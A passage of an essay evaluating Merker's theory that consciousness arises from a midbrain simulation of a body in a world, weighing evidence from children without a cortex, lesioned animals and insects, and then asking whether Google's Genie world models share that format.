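Merker attributes the opening to a difference between the senses. Touch and hearing cover every direction around the egocenter, but vision covers only part of the surroundings and also shows us our own body. The model must therefore join the distant visual world to the nearby visual body. In his view, the opening is a "neural fiction" through which the brain inserts the distant scene.

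The argument gives good reason to think that the layout of experience differs from the optics of the head, but weaker reason to think that everything we experience belongs to a model. A robot with two cameras could calculate directions from the midpoint between them, even though that point is inside a solid metal case. Its unobstructed "lines of sight" from there would just be a convenient way to describe where things are. Someone who thinks that we perceive the physical street directly could say much the same about the egocenter.

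Merker also cites evidence from change blindness, in which people fail to notice large changes to a scene in front of them. Electrical stimulation at the right place in the superior colliculus can counteract this failure. This evidence supports the view that the brain constructs what we experience, but many theories that put consciousness in the cortex also accept that view.

### The blank at the origin

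Merker uses a short exercise to explain why we never experience the egocenter itself. You look at something across the room and then, without moving your eyes, bring your attention back along the line of sight towards yourself. It passes nearer and nearer things until it reaches the shadowy edges of your eye sockets. Just past them is a blank, where you experience nothing. If you continue in the same direction, your attention reaches the back of your head and then the wall behind you. Things get more distant again on the far side of the blank, so the blank must be where you are.

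Everything except the origin has a direction and a distance from it. The origin has no direction from itself, so attention cannot turn towards it, much as an eye cannot look at itself. On Merker's account, the philosopher David Hume found only perceptions when he searched his mind for a self because he was looking for the origin of his own view.

Geometry does not fully explain why we find nothing at our own viewpoint. A viewpoint cannot appear at a distance from itself, but something else could occupy its position. A street map can have a dot where its reader is standing, and a coordinate system can store an object at distance zero. We find nothing at the viewpoint partly because the brain's model happens to leave that position empty.

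In *The Brain's Need for Sensory Consciousness*, a talk followed by a long online discussion, Merker (2012) answered the objection that the egocenter is a homunculus, a little observer in the head who would need another observer inside its own head, and so on forever. He replied that this regress begins only if the observing part duplicates the whole system it observes. His egocenter is a geometric point with a mechanism for picking a winner among competing targets, which makes it far simpler than the model it belongs to.

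### One estimate from many possibilities

Merker thinks the cortex keeps several possibilities open, and an example shows why this would help. Suppose that at dusk the cortex gives a dark shape a 60 percent chance of being a bush and a 40 percent chance of being a dog. The shape then moves slightly, which is three times as likely if it is a dog as if it is a bush. The probability of a dog rises to (0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or about 67 percent. If the cortex had kept only the bush, it could not have made this correction.

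Delaying final estimates in the cortex is thus useful, but the animal has to look somewhere now. We also ordinarily see one definite object, such as a bush, rather than a shape that is 60 percent bush. If we see a dog there a moment later, it is because the global best estimate has changed.

The brain has only the few hundred milliseconds between gaze shifts to produce each estimate. In that time, it must make its conclusions about objects, directions and the body's position consistent with one another. If a hand is resting on a table, for example, the hand and the tabletop must be at the same height. Merker calls this process constraint satisfaction, since each conclusion limits what the others can be.

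In his 2012 abstract, Merker claims that the contents of this estimate are the only neural activity that is conscious, and that nothing needs to be "added" to make them so. He says they are conscious as a direct consequence of the format that such an estimate must have. Of all Merker's statements, this one most supports the idea that the format could be enough for consciousness.

One participant in the discussion objected that a detailed internal model would be too demanding for a brain to maintain. Merker answered that the model is exactly as detailed as our experience, which is less detailed than it seems. The figure of 164,000 picture elements for one eye's view supports his answer. That is about the size of a 405 by 405 picture, and less than a fifth of the number of pixels in a single frame of 720p video.

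Merker's extrapolation from this number to a few million neurons for all the senses is loose, because a picture element and a neuron are different kinds of unit. Colour, depth and the identity of objects also need room. The calculation makes it reasonable to look for the estimate in a small structure, but several small structures would each be large enough.

### From the colliculus to the pulvinar

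One of them is the superior colliculus, Merker's original choice. A macaque has almost 2 million neurons there, and Merker extrapolates from this to about 5 million in a human. But he came to think that the colliculus represents too little about what things look like. Many of its cells respond to a patch of colour without distinguishing one hue from another. They also lose much of the information about edge orientation that they receive from the visual cortex, and those that respond to depth do so only coarsely. We experience a colourful world of solid objects, so Merker rejected the colliculus as the site of ordinary human experience.

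He then looked for a structure with internal connections that could quickly reconcile information from many cortical areas. Most of the thalamus lacks such connections, but the dorsal pulvinar has unusual inhibitory cells whose long fibres run between the zones that belong to different cortical areas. Their reach is not global, which suggests to Merker that they adjust many conclusions to one another instead of selecting just one.

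Other findings fit his proposal. In one study he cites, the activity of pulvinar cells tracked an animal's awareness of a stimulus more closely than activity in visual areas of the cortex did. Some pulvinar activity also varies with confidence in a perceptual judgement, and temporarily inactivating the pulvinar disrupts the choice between plans of action.

Merker says none of this proves his conjecture, and the detailed wiring of the inhibitory cells was unknown when he wrote. The pulvinar also exchanges signals with much of the cortex, so a theory in which consciousness depends on loops between the two could explain the same results. Mudrik (2025) notes that all five theories in a 2022 debate relied mainly on cortical mechanisms, although some also included loops through the thalamus, and contrasts them with theories such as Merker's.

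In the revised account, the colliculus still provides the origin. It selects the next gaze target and sends it to the thalamus as a direction. These directions all start from the same point, although no signal needs to encode where that point is. The cortex can learn the point's position from how its sensory input changes with each gaze shift, and the pulvinar's estimate then has an implicit viewpoint.

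A perspective drawing similarly implies a viewpoint. According to WebExhibits, people looking at such a picture infer where its viewpoint is and feel as if they were looking from there. When a film camera pans, the audience may feel themselves turning, although they know they are sitting in a cinema. In Merker's revised account, we are rarely aware of deciding where to glance next because the colliculus makes that decision outside the structure whose contents we experience.

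### Whether perspective explains experience

In the 2012 discussion, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected to Merker that a camera or telescope also has an optical field, and that a perspective is conscious because someone feels it. He thought that describing the perspective in more detail would not explain how or why an organism feels anything instead of merely functioning.

Merker first objected to the word "feel". He argued that Harnad was using it as a synonym for being conscious, so saying that hearing a sound must also feel like something added no further requirement. But he accepted the underlying distinction between performing a function and having an experience, and called explaining experience "a tall order". He defended the study of perspective as an early step, arguing that we need to know more about consciousness than its name before we can explain it.

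Merker also predicted that a machine that behaved exactly as we do, in all circumstances and forever, would need a subsystem that met every criterion of a conscious mode of functioning. He expected that our brains would turn out to have one too. Harnad agreed that such a machine would probably feel, but replied that finding the subsystem would show only that it accompanies feeling.

The camera is a weak counterexample because it has no model of its own body or of a stable world around it. But Harnad could substitute a robot that has both, and the question of why it should experience anything would remain. Merker had raised this difficulty for a rival theory, Bernard Baars's global workspace, which holds that conscious contents are those the brain broadcasts widely. He told Baars that the workspace would seem to function well without its contents being conscious. The same objection applies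 to Merker's own account of a body in a world around a viewpoint.

Merker's format still has an advantage over broadcasting because it accounts for particular features of experience, such as its single viewpoint and steady surroundings. A theory of consciousness has to explain those features, and a brain system that shares them is a sensible place to look. But that does not show that everything with the same layout has experience. *Full body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood* (Blanke, 2009) uses the term "weak" first-person perspective for a purely geometrical feature of an egocentric model, which includes a spatial frame of reference and a representation of the whole body. Merker's evidence from vision supports a perspective in this weak sense, but does not establish his further hypothesis that the format makes its contents conscious.

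### What the format requires

Merker's 2007 definition of the simulation also mentions the motives that bias it and the orienting movements that it helps control. Those belong to the use of the format. The format itself has four requirements:

- A spatial world. The system represents where things are in a space around it, including things that are currently out of view. A record of how the present scene looks is not enough.
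- A separate mobile body within that world. The system represents the body as something that can change its posture and position while the world stays the same. A picture with a pair of hands in the foreground may have no such body behind it.
- A shared origin. The system locates both the world and the parts of the body relative to one point. In Merker's account, this point is inside the simulated head and never appears among the contents.
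- A world that stays stable as the body moves. When the eyes, head or body turn, the system changes its record of the body and leaves stationary objects where they were, like the cup that stayed at 40°.

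## Evidence from children without a cortex, lesioned animals and insects

No scan shows whether a brain contains a simulated body in a simulated world, but researchers can observe what people and animals still do when large parts of the brain are missing. Merker's theory makes a risky prediction about such cases. If the upper brainstem can run a simple version of the simulation on its own, a mammal that never had a working cortex should still turn towards things, want some of them, act on what it wants, and have some experience while it does so. Observation can test whether the behaviour occurs, but whether it is evidence of experience depends on how one interprets it.

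### Surgery on patients who stayed awake

Penfield and Jasper's 1954 proposal drew on 750 operations for severe epilepsy. The patients had only local anaesthetic, so they could talk to the surgeons who were removing large pieces of their cortex. The patients lost particular abilities, depending on where the surgeons cut, but according to Merker they stayed conscious during the removal.

The surgeons also stimulated the cortex with weak currents to find areas they should spare, and sometimes set off seizures by accident. The stimulation never produced the complete electrical pattern of an absence seizure, though it produced every other kind of seizure. In an absence seizure, a person stares blankly and stops responding for a few seconds, then carries on. These seizures begin in both hemispheres at once and may consist of little more than a lapse of consciousness, so Penfield and Jasper suspected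 that they start in the upper brainstem.

Robert Glassman, a psychologist who commented on the 2007 article, thought the operations gave little evidence about where consciousness is, because the remaining cortex might have compensated quickly or duplicated the functions of what the surgeons removed. Later work also weakened the argument from seizures by finding that absence seizures can start in the cortex, although structures beneath it take part.

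Adults with massive damage to both hemispheres usually enter a vegetative state, in which they are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. Merker answers that such damage also disrupts the brainstem, which normally receives a lot of input from the cortex. Children who lose the cortex before birth are a better test, because their brainstems never came to depend on it.

### Children with hydranencephaly

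In hydranencephaly, most of the cerebral hemispheres disappear before birth, often after a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem is usually intact. According to the clinical review *Hydranencephaly*, most affected children die before birth. Some of the others live for decades, often with seizures and cerebral palsy. Doctors have routinely classed such children as vegetative because they lack a cortex.

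The neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues visited four such children at home and reported in 1999 that all four were conscious. According to *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?* (Andersson, 2020), nobody had previously documented what these children could do in their own homes. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* describes one of them, a girl whose scan had shown almost no cortex. A neurologist had compared her brain to a reptile's. At five, she smiled when Shewmon was friendly to her and looked at objects he brought close. She brightened at happy songs and often cried at sad ones. On car rides, she cried when the car stopped and calmed down when it moved again.

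Merker joined an internet group for parents and carers in February 2003. He read more than 26,000 of their e-mails and kept about 1,200 with informative observations. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, partly at Disney World, and recorded four hours of video. The children were aged 10 months to 5 years. He saw them smile, laugh, fuss and cry in response to what was going on, and prefer particular toys, tunes and people. A few took some initiative within their severe physical limits, for example by kicking at hanging trinkets to make a noise or pressing a switch to start a favourite toy.

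This material shows that such behaviour occurs, but not how common it is, since Merker chose which messages to keep and met only five families. A later survey gives a better idea. In *Consciousness without cortex*, Aleman and Merker (2014) asked 108 caregivers 106 questions about behaviour, and around 90 caregivers answered each question.

| Question about the child | Caregivers answering | Yes |
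|---|---|---|
| Feels pain? | 92 | 96% |
| Can hear? | 95 | 93% |
| Smiles? | 95 | 89% |
| Turns head to sound? | 96 | 86% |
| Knows family from strangers? | 94 | 83% |
| Can see? | 91 | 31%, and 39% "sometimes" |
| Activates switches purposefully? | 88 | 31% |
| Can make choices? | 89 | 27% |
| Reaches for objects? | 90 | 26% |
| Ever touches or turns to a part that hurts? | 90 | 9% |

Parents might exaggerate what their children can do. Aleman and Merker reply that parents could easily have done so on the last question, since almost any movement of the hand towards a sore place would have justified a "yes", but 91 percent said "no". This is good evidence that the caregivers were honest about what they had seen, but weaker evidence for their interpretations of it, such as that the child feels pain. The families also volunteered through support groups, and 29 of the children had died by the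 time of the survey, so some answers came from memory.

The children in the survey clearly seem to have needs and feelings, and most turn towards sounds, but few choose or reach for things. Their motor disabilities may explain why so few do, and poor sight makes reaching harder. Even so, the survey supports emotion and orienting much better than it supports Merker's selection triangle, a system that matches needs, targets and actions.

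### Leftover cortex

Hydranencephaly seldom destroys the whole cortex. In their commentaries, Coenen, Susanne Watkins and Geraint Rees, and others suggested that the remaining cortex could account for the children's behavior.

Merker's main reply compares hearing with sight. The surviving patches often include visual cortex but hardly ever auditory cortex. If the children relied on these patches to see and hear, they should see well and hear badly, but the survey found the opposite. The brainstem's auditory system is intact in these children, while the optic nerve is often damaged because it shares a blood supply with the lost tissue.

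The reply is persuasive about hearing. The children's poor sight is weaker evidence, because a damaged optic nerve would impair vision even if the remaining visual cortex worked normally. Some children also keep strips of cortex along the midline, extending towards the front of the brain. Comparing hearing with sight doesn't rule out that these strips contribute to emotion or to recognising people.

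A case from 1926 avoids the problem of cortical remnants. The neurologist Eduard Gamper filmed a girl and later found under the microscope that she had no neural tissue above the thalamus and that her thalamus did not function. According to Merker, she still had a human smile, which differs from an ape's. But smiling is simpler than telling one's mother from a stranger. Merker agreed that children with no cortex at all need systematic study before anyone can say how much the remnants contribute in hydranencephaly.

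### From responding to experiencing

Watkins and Rees objected that nearly any organism with a central nervous system responds to its surroundings. Researchers usually count people as conscious of something if they can report it, in words or with a deliberate movement, and these children can't clearly do either. Merker accepted that responsiveness alone proves nothing, but said he was using it as neurologists do, as a rough sign of consciousness in a species whose healthy members are conscious. He added that specialists who re-examine patients diagnosed as vegetative often find that the patients were conscious all along, and make the opposite correction less often.

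Merker gives particular weight to absence seizures. In the survey, 60 percent of 101 caregivers said their child had blank, unresponsive spells, and most found it easy to tell when the child was back. Aleman and Merker argue that the child is awake throughout, so what returns at the end can only be consciousness.

But the caregivers see responsiveness disappear and return, so the argument works only if responsiveness goes together with experience in these children, which is the point in dispute. Glassman suggested that the spells might just be a loss of arousal. When the survey came out, nobody had made physiological recordings of the spells in these children, although one earlier study had found other seizures in a child with no cortical tissue.

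Philosophy of Brains' *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* proposed a different test, based on the children's sleep. Distinct REM and non-REM phases like ours would be evidence that they have experiences, since most vivid dreams occur during REM sleep. But the brainstem generates REM sleep, so a child could have both phases without dreaming or feeling anything.

Consciousness researchers have made little use of this evidence. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* calls it a "cold case", a finding that bears on theories but that nobody uses to compare them. It gives the example of Smith's argument that children without a cortex have experiences but lack the kind of access to them that reasoning and report require. Smith relies on the children's different emotional reactions to caregivers and strangers, which are among the better-supported findings in the survey.

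### Rats and cats without a cortex

In animals, surgeons can remove the cortex and check afterwards how much they took out. Merker relies largely on the neuroscientist Ian Whishaw's work on rats. After recovering, rats without a cortex stand, climb, swim, groom, play, eat and defend themselves. A casual visitor to the laboratory would not be able to tell them from intact rats, though an expert could. They mate, and females that lost the cortex as newborns can raise their own pups, with some deficiencies. Rats without a cortex also do as well as intact rats on several learning tests. Cats that lost the cortex in infancy find their way around by sight and touch, and can learn to tell two visual patterns apart in a simple maze.

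Electrical stimulation of intact animals gives matching results. Stimulating the midbrain or the region just in front of it tends to set off complete, natural-looking behaviour, such as an attack or a search for food. Stimulating places further forward or back more often produces fragments of behaviour.

Walter Freeman, a neurobiologist, asked which cortex the surgeons had removed. Mammals have a six-layered neocortex and an older, three-layered cortex that includes the hippocampus and handles smell. Freeman had watched a colleague temporarily silence a rat's neocortex with potassium chloride and noticed surprisingly little change. But in a laboratory he visited, animals that had lost all their cortex and the input side of the basal ganglia showed only blind, automatic movements. He concluded that purposeful behaviour depends mainly on the older cortex.

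Merker replied that the surgeons in the studies he cited had removed the neocortex and a strip of partly older cortex. Male rats mated just as well when they lost the hippocampus too. In another experiment, rats without any cerebral hemispheres still learned to avoid something unpleasant. This is a much narrower ability than raising pups, so Freeman may be right that the richest behaviour needs some of the older tissue.

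These animals show that a mammal can coordinate its needs, targets and actions without a neocortex, but not whether it uses a spatial model of its body and surroundings to do so. A rat that climbs over a ledge to reach food may be using such a model, or it may be linking one cue to the next. An experimenter would have to hide the food and start the rat from an unfamiliar position to tell the difference.

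### A second injury that restores a lost ability

If a surgeon removes the visual areas of a cat's right hemisphere, the cat permanently stops responding to the sight of anything on its left. In 1966 James Sprague reported that a second injury, to the midbrain, partly cured such cats. After he removed the left superior colliculus, or cut some of the fibres that connect the two colliculi, the cats again turned towards moving objects on their left and approached them.

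This happens because the first operation also disables the colliculus on the damaged side. It loses its input from the cortex but still receives strong inhibition, some of it from the substantia nigra on the other side of the brain. The second operation reduces this inhibition, so the colliculus can resume some of its work.

Merker concludes from this, more generally, that when damage to the cortex abolishes an ability, part of the cause may be that the damage has also stopped a brainstem mechanism from working. If we overlook that mechanism, we will credit the cortex with too much. The same warning applies to blindness after cortical damage, which researchers often cite as evidence against him.

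The cats recover only partly. They can locate a moving object but still can't distinguish visual patterns. This fits the meagre world that Merker imagines for the midbrain alone, which has spots of motion but no solid objects. It also fits an unconscious reflex that turns the head towards movement, and the cats' behaviour doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Monkeys without a colliculus

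If the colliculus settles the competition among targets, animals that lose it should choose targets badly but still be able to reach them. Macaques with collicular lesions can still move their eyes onto a target, but they make a smaller variety of eye and orienting movements and are unusually hard to distract. Merker compares them to a well-organized army that has lost its commander and carries on fighting. These results fit his theory, but they would also fit a theory in which the colliculus directs attention and does not contribute to experience.

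More recent work suggests that the colliculus does more than relay signals for eye movements. Peysakhovich and colleagues (2024), in *Primate superior colliculus is causally engaged in abstract higher-order cognition*, trained macaques to sort visual patterns into learned categories, in a task that did not require them to look in different directions. Cells in the colliculus distinguished the categories more strongly than cells in a part of the parietal cortex already known to contribute to such decisions. When the experimenters temporarily inactivated the colliculus, the monkeys got markedly worse at the task. This supports Merker's view that the colliculus takes part in decisions, although the monkeys had a full cortex, and their ability to sort patterns does not by itself show that they experienced them.

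### Whether the colliculus is enough for experience, or needed for it

Merker predicted that no conscious content will give way to another unless the midbrain system takes part, even if the eyes stay still. This prediction separates his theory from most others. In support, he cited an imaging study by Watkins and colleagues in which a sound sometimes altered what people saw. The colliculus was more active when people experienced the illusion than when they did not, although the stimuli were the same and the participants kept their eyes on one point.

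Watkins and Rees, who had both worked on the study, argued that activity in the colliculus is not sufficient for awareness, because it also occurs in people with blindsight. When a moving stimulus appears in the blind part of such a person's visual field, the colliculus can respond although the person denies seeing anything. Its activity can even vary with the emotion on a face that the person doesn't report seeing.

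Merker replied that the best-studied of these people, known as GY, may not have been blind in the relevant sense. For years GY said he was aware of "something" in his blind field, but it was not like seeing. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth then asked him to match the "something" to artificial displays in his good field, and he matched it to a visual one. Merker suggests that GY had been denying that he saw an object, and that his colliculus could have produced the bare impression of movement he did have.

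A later patient, described in *Conscious visual abilities in a patient with early bilateral occipital damage*, also had some conscious vision. He had no primary visual cortex on either side but said he could see fast motion. These findings weaken the claim that blindsight proves vision without experience, but they don't show that the colliculus is enough for experience, since both patients had plenty of other cortex.

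Watkins and Rees also doubted that the colliculus is necessary, and gave three reasons:

- People can see light that stimulates only the short-wavelength cones of the eye, which send no direct signals to the colliculus.
- Stimulating the visual cortex with electrodes makes people see things, although the signal bypasses the usual routes from the eye.
- A patient studied by Rodger Weddell remained aware after damage to the colliculi on both sides.

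Merker answered the first two by pointing out that the colliculus gets much of its information from the cortex, so signals from the cones or from an electrode could still reach it that way. This is anatomically sound, but it makes his claim hard to refute, because nearly any activity in the visual cortex could reach the colliculus by some route. Only an experiment that blocks those routes would count against it.

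Weddell's patient came close to such an experiment. A tumour was growing in the roof of the patient's midbrain, and an emergency operation had damaged the frontal cortex. As the tumour spread, the patient neglected one side of space and later the other, which suggests that the midbrain influences what reaches awareness. But the patient could still detect small lights in a standard test of the visual field. When someone notices a light, one conscious content replaces another, and Merker had predicted that this replacement would not happen without the midbrain.

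Merker conceded that if the tumour had really disconnected the colliculi, which was uncertain, the prediction was too broad. He noted that the test shows only one light at a time, and suggested that the midbrain may be necessary only when several things compete for awareness. This keeps the link with target selection but concedes a lot, because a light in an otherwise empty field is about as simple as visual experience gets, and it apparently reached this patient's awareness without the structure Merker had put at the centre of his theory. His later view that the pulvinar is the site of human experience fits the case better.

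Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop*, recorded directly from the thalamus and frontal cortex of patients who were trying to detect very faint images. Activity that distinguished seen from unseen images appeared earlier and more strongly in certain inner parts of the thalamus than in the frontal cortex. So a region below the cortex seems to do more than keep the cortex active. But they place this region in a loop with the frontal cortex, which leaves open whether it could support any experience by itself.

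### Spiders that plan a detour

All the evidence so far comes from vertebrates, whose brains share one basic plan. If the theory is about an arrangement and its function, other anatomies might implement that arrangement just as well.

Emmanuel Gilissen, a zoologist, raised the case of *Portia*, a jumping spider about a centimetre long that hunts other spiders. When *Portia* can't reach its prey directly, it takes a detour, even if it must first walk away from the prey and lose sight of it. Lions have similar habits. The spider solves such problems more slowly than a cat would, and its eyes have thousands of light-sensitive cells, while a human retina has more than 150 million.

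Merker welcomed the example and replied that evolution often produces the same solution twice, so it is unsafe to assume that only our near relatives are conscious. He advised researchers studying more distant species to look first for an interface between action selection, target selection and motivation that controls orienting, "with scrutiny of its format coming next". He said he was tempted to look for one in *Portia*.

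The order makes practical sense, because it is easier to trace how the parts of a small brain connect than to work out how they represent space. It also means that anyone who follows the advice will examine the format only in systems that already use it. A system that represents a body and world in detail but has no needs would be ruled out at the first step. However, Merker was advising zoologists on where to search, and that advice need not be part of a definition of consciousness.

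### Whether insects have a midbrain of their own

In 2007 Merker used insects as a contrast to vertebrates. Much of an insect's nervous system lies in clusters along its body, and the brain is in a sense only the front cluster. An ant can survive without its brain and, with suitable stimulation, still perform many of its complex movements. But those movements are no longer related to distant things, which suggests that the brain supplies this relation, the subject of Merker's theory.

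In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, Andrew Barron and Colin Klein (2016) accepted Merker's account of the vertebrate midbrain and argued that structures in the insect brain serve the same function. One is the central complex, which tracks the direction the insect is facing and helps it steer. The insect brain combines this directional information with memory, sensory information and the insect's current needs. Barron and Klein concluded that insects have experiences too, and that experience may date back to the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago.

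Barron and Klein compared what insects and simpler animals can do. A hungry nematode worm moves about more and spreads into new areas, but it does not appear to head for food beyond the reach of its senses. A hungry ant or bee returns to a place where it found food before, so it needs some record of places it cannot currently perceive and some way to relate them to its own position. Barron and Klein denied experience to nematodes and jellyfish on these grounds.

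The insect evidence supports a shared function better than it supports the full nested format. A foraging desert ant wanders about and then runs almost straight back to its nest. It could do this by continually updating two numbers, the distance and direction home, without representing a world of objects with a separate, movable body in it. The central complex may hold much more than those two numbers, but skilful navigation alone does not show that it does.

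Several researchers objected in the same journal. Brian Key and two colleagues denied that insects can tell us anything about subjective experience. Shelley Adamo, who studies insect behaviour, asked whether Barron and Klein had explained consciousness or merely redefined it. Malte Schilling and Holk Cruse, who build controllers for walking robots based on insects, preferred to set aside the question of experience and ask whether a system uses an internal simulation for prediction. A robot could meet that standard, but it differs from Merker's, because his simulation represents the present.

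In their reply, *Crawling around the hard problem of consciousness*, Klein and Barron did not claim to have solved the hard problem, which is to explain why any physical process comes with experience at all. They argued that if a certain kind of processing supports experience in vertebrates, we have reason to expect experience where we find the same kind of processing in insects. The comparison is reasonable, but the evidence from children and lesioned animals has not established that this processing supports experience in vertebrates. Anyone who thinks that vertebrates need a cortex for experience can accept all that Barron and Klein say about insect brains and still reject their conclusion.

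Scientists have nonetheless become more open to the idea that animals without a cortex are conscious. According to Scientific American, nearly 600 have signed the 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which states that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates. Seth signed it, although he still leans towards the cortex as the basis of consciousness.

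### Why animals do not separate the format from its use

To test whether the format is enough for experience, researchers would want to study a creature that has a simulated body in a simulated world but never uses the simulation to decide anything. None of these cases involves such a creature.

In Merker's theory, the simulation is in use as soon as it helps settle what matters most and where to turn. A child with hydranencephaly who can't reach for a toy may still want it and turn towards its sound, so even the children who can do very little may not be examples of simulators that choose no actions. In Weddell's patient and the macaques, damage to the colliculi impaired one route between the simulated world and behaviour but left others open, since they still had a cortex, basal ganglia and a hypothalamus through which needs could influence choices.

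Insects lack a vertebrate midbrain, but their brains also use a model of the world to choose actions. If insects are conscious, experience does not require a vertebrate midbrain, but this would not show whether it depends on the model's format or on how the model is used. Evolution can be expected to produce the two together, because an animal that maintained a model of the world without acting on it would waste energy. Engineers do not face this constraint and can build a model of a world for somebody else to act in.

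## Genie 3 compared with Merker's format

Genie 3 simulates a world for a person or an artificial agent to move about in, and chooses none of the moves itself. Whether it has Merker's format depends on how it generates its images and what information it keeps from one image to the next. Merker wrote about brains, and Google's descriptions of Genie do not mention him, so the comparison is an inference from what each has published.

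### How Genie turns a command into a picture

A 720p picture has about 920,000 pixels (1,280 × 720), and each pixel needs three numbers for its colour. At 24 frames per second, a simulator has about 42 milliseconds to produce each picture. It saves a lot of computation by predicting a compressed version and then expanding it.

*Genie* (2024), the paper on the first model in the series, describes how this works. A video tokenizer compresses frames into tokens, which are codes from a fixed list, and can turn tokens back into frames. A dynamics model takes the tokens of the earlier frames and the latest action, and predicts the tokens of the next frame. In symbols, the system draws each new frame from

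p(next frame | earlier frames, command)

which stands for the probability of each possible next frame, given the frames so far and the command. One step of a session goes like this:

1. The player presses a key, and the system converts it into a code for an action.
2. The dynamics model combines this code with the tokens of the earlier frames and assigns probabilities to the possible tokens of the next frame.
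3. The system draws one set of tokens according to those probabilities.
4. The tokenizer turns them into a picture, which joins the earlier frames for the following step.

Suppose the player walks round a corner and sees a place that no earlier frame has shown. Given the street so far, the model might in effect give a bakery a 60 percent chance and a bank 40 percent. If it samples the bakery, later frames have to be consistent with that bakery.

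Most videos come with no record of which buttons anyone pressed. The first Genie therefore used a latent action model, which infers a code for what changed between two successive frames. The dynamics model then learns what usually follows each code. But two frames may not be enough to tell whether the camera turned right or the surroundings moved left, which is the problem of movement that Merker started from. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) describes a reconstruction of Genie with a variant that uses the recorded actions of the agent in the training videos. This removes the need to infer the action, but a label such as "turn right" is still not a model of a body turning.

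Google has published much less about the newer models. Parker-Holder and Fruchter confirm that Genie 3 creates its worlds frame by frame from a description and the user's actions, and that each frame must take into account the growing series of earlier ones. They do not give its architecture, size or training data, or explain how it encodes commands. For Genie 4, a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟* (2026), reports that the developers call the system a hybrid of language models and a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a picture remains. Hang Qi, one of the engineers, told interviewers that the same model predicts the sound and the pictures together.

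The formula still describes these systems, though Genie 4 generates sound as well as images. But two systems that fit the formula equally well could have completely different internal representations. The 2024 paper is therefore a guide to the general procedure, but we can't use it to determine whether Genie 3 contains a body or a world.

The published figures for the newer models are not all consistent:

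| Version | Resolution | Frames per second | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3, as announced in August 2025 | 720p | 24 | A few minutes |
| Genie 3 in Project Genie, from January 2026 | 720p | 20–24 | 60 seconds |
| Genie 4, October and November 2026 | 720p | Not stated | Around a minute, or up to two |

The Project Genie figures come from the technology news site 9to5Google. Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) gives the resolution of Genie 4, and its product page gives the figure of around a minute. But Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. That is double only if the limit refers to Project Genie's 60-second sessions, since Google had already promised a few minutes when it announced Genie 3. Google may also limit users to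 shorter sessions than the model can manage. Either way, a typical session lasts a few thousand frames at most.

### A 30° turn to the right

Imagine a player facing down a generated street, with a lamp post 20° to the right. Assume that the picture covers 90° from edge to edge and follows the ordinary rules of perspective. The lamp post then appears 233 pixels to the right of the centre. When the player turns 30° to the right, it should move to 113 pixels left of the centre:

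| Moment | Direction the player faces | Lamp post's direction in the world | Lamp post in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | 0° | 20° | 233 pixels right of centre |
| After turning 30° right | 30° | 20° | 113 pixels left of centre |
| After turning 180° in all | 180° | 20° | Out of view |

A system with Merker's format would have something corresponding to every column. It would update its record of the player's direction, keep the lamp post recorded at 20°, and compute the picture from these two records. The world as the system represents it would stay still, as the cup did for the man who turned his head.

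But a system could produce the same second picture using only the last column. It could learn from many videos that "turn right" makes everything slide left by a certain amount, slide the old picture accordingly, and fill the gap. The gap is more than a third of the new picture, showing directions that were outside the old one. Filling it plausibly is difficult, but it does not require a record of where anything is.

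A turn is also unusually easy to imitate. When a camera turns on the spot, an object's shift in the picture depends on its direction, not its distance, so the system could get every shift right without representing depth. A sidestep is harder because nearer objects shift more. If the player moves half a metre to the right, a post 2 metres straight ahead shifts by 160 pixels and a building 20 metres ahead by 16. A generator that gets sidesteps right must have some substitute for distance, though perhaps only for things currently in the picture.

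The system has to do more when the player turns around and then back, because the player expects to see the same lamp post in the same place. A system that only slides pictures has lost the lamp post by then, while one with a map of the street still has it at 20°. But the dynamics model could also pass this test without a map, because it has access to earlier frames. It could detect that the left turns have cancelled the right turns and copy the lamp post from a frame made before the player turned. This would amount to keeping a running total of the turns, much as a desert ant could keep one of its distance and direction from the nest.

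Turning in a full circle would make the test stricter. If the picture slides as if each 30° turn were only 29°, twelve turns fall 12° short of a circle, and the street behind the player doesn't join up with the street in front. A system with a stable world has to fit everything around the player into 360°, while a system that joins one strip of scenery to the next is constrained only by frames that already show the starting point. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that errors tend to accumulate when a model generates an environment frame by frame, and that this makes the task harder than generating a whole video at once.

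### Places outside the picture

To meet Merker's first requirement, a generator needs a record of where things are around the body, including things it is not currently showing. It does not need solid objects or exact distances, because the simplest simulated world Merker imagines is a flat map.

Genie 3 gives some evidence of this. In one demonstration, trees beside a building in a Greek temple scene stay the same over 40 seconds as they go in and out of view. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that its visual memory goes back as far as one minute. Oasis was much less consistent. Willison found that it would replace the whole world after a glance at the sky.

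Parker-Holder and Fruchter contrast Genie 3 with two methods that start from an explicit three-dimensional representation. A NeRF is a neural network that stores the colour and density of each point in a scene, while Gaussian splatting builds a scene from many coloured blobs, each with a position in space. Both methods store the lamp post's position even when nobody is looking at it, and an engineer can find that position in the data. Genie 3 does not need to start from such a representation. Its consistency is "emergent", meaning that it developed in training and the designers did not build it in.

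This is compatible with both possibilities. A network that has to predict millions of camera movements might develop an internal layout of the scene because that is an efficient way to predict them. It might equally learn to find the right earlier frame and adapt it.

The one-minute limit is some evidence that Genie 3 retrieves past frames rather than using a lasting map. Suppose a player sees a red door, turns away and turns back after 90 seconds. If the frames showing the door are still available, the model might assign a red door a probability of 95 percent. If only the last 60 seconds are available, it has to infer a likely door from the kind of street, and red might get 10 percent. A system that had copied the door into a lasting map would not need the old frames. The evidence is weak because a map can also lose old entries, and people forget what is behind them too.

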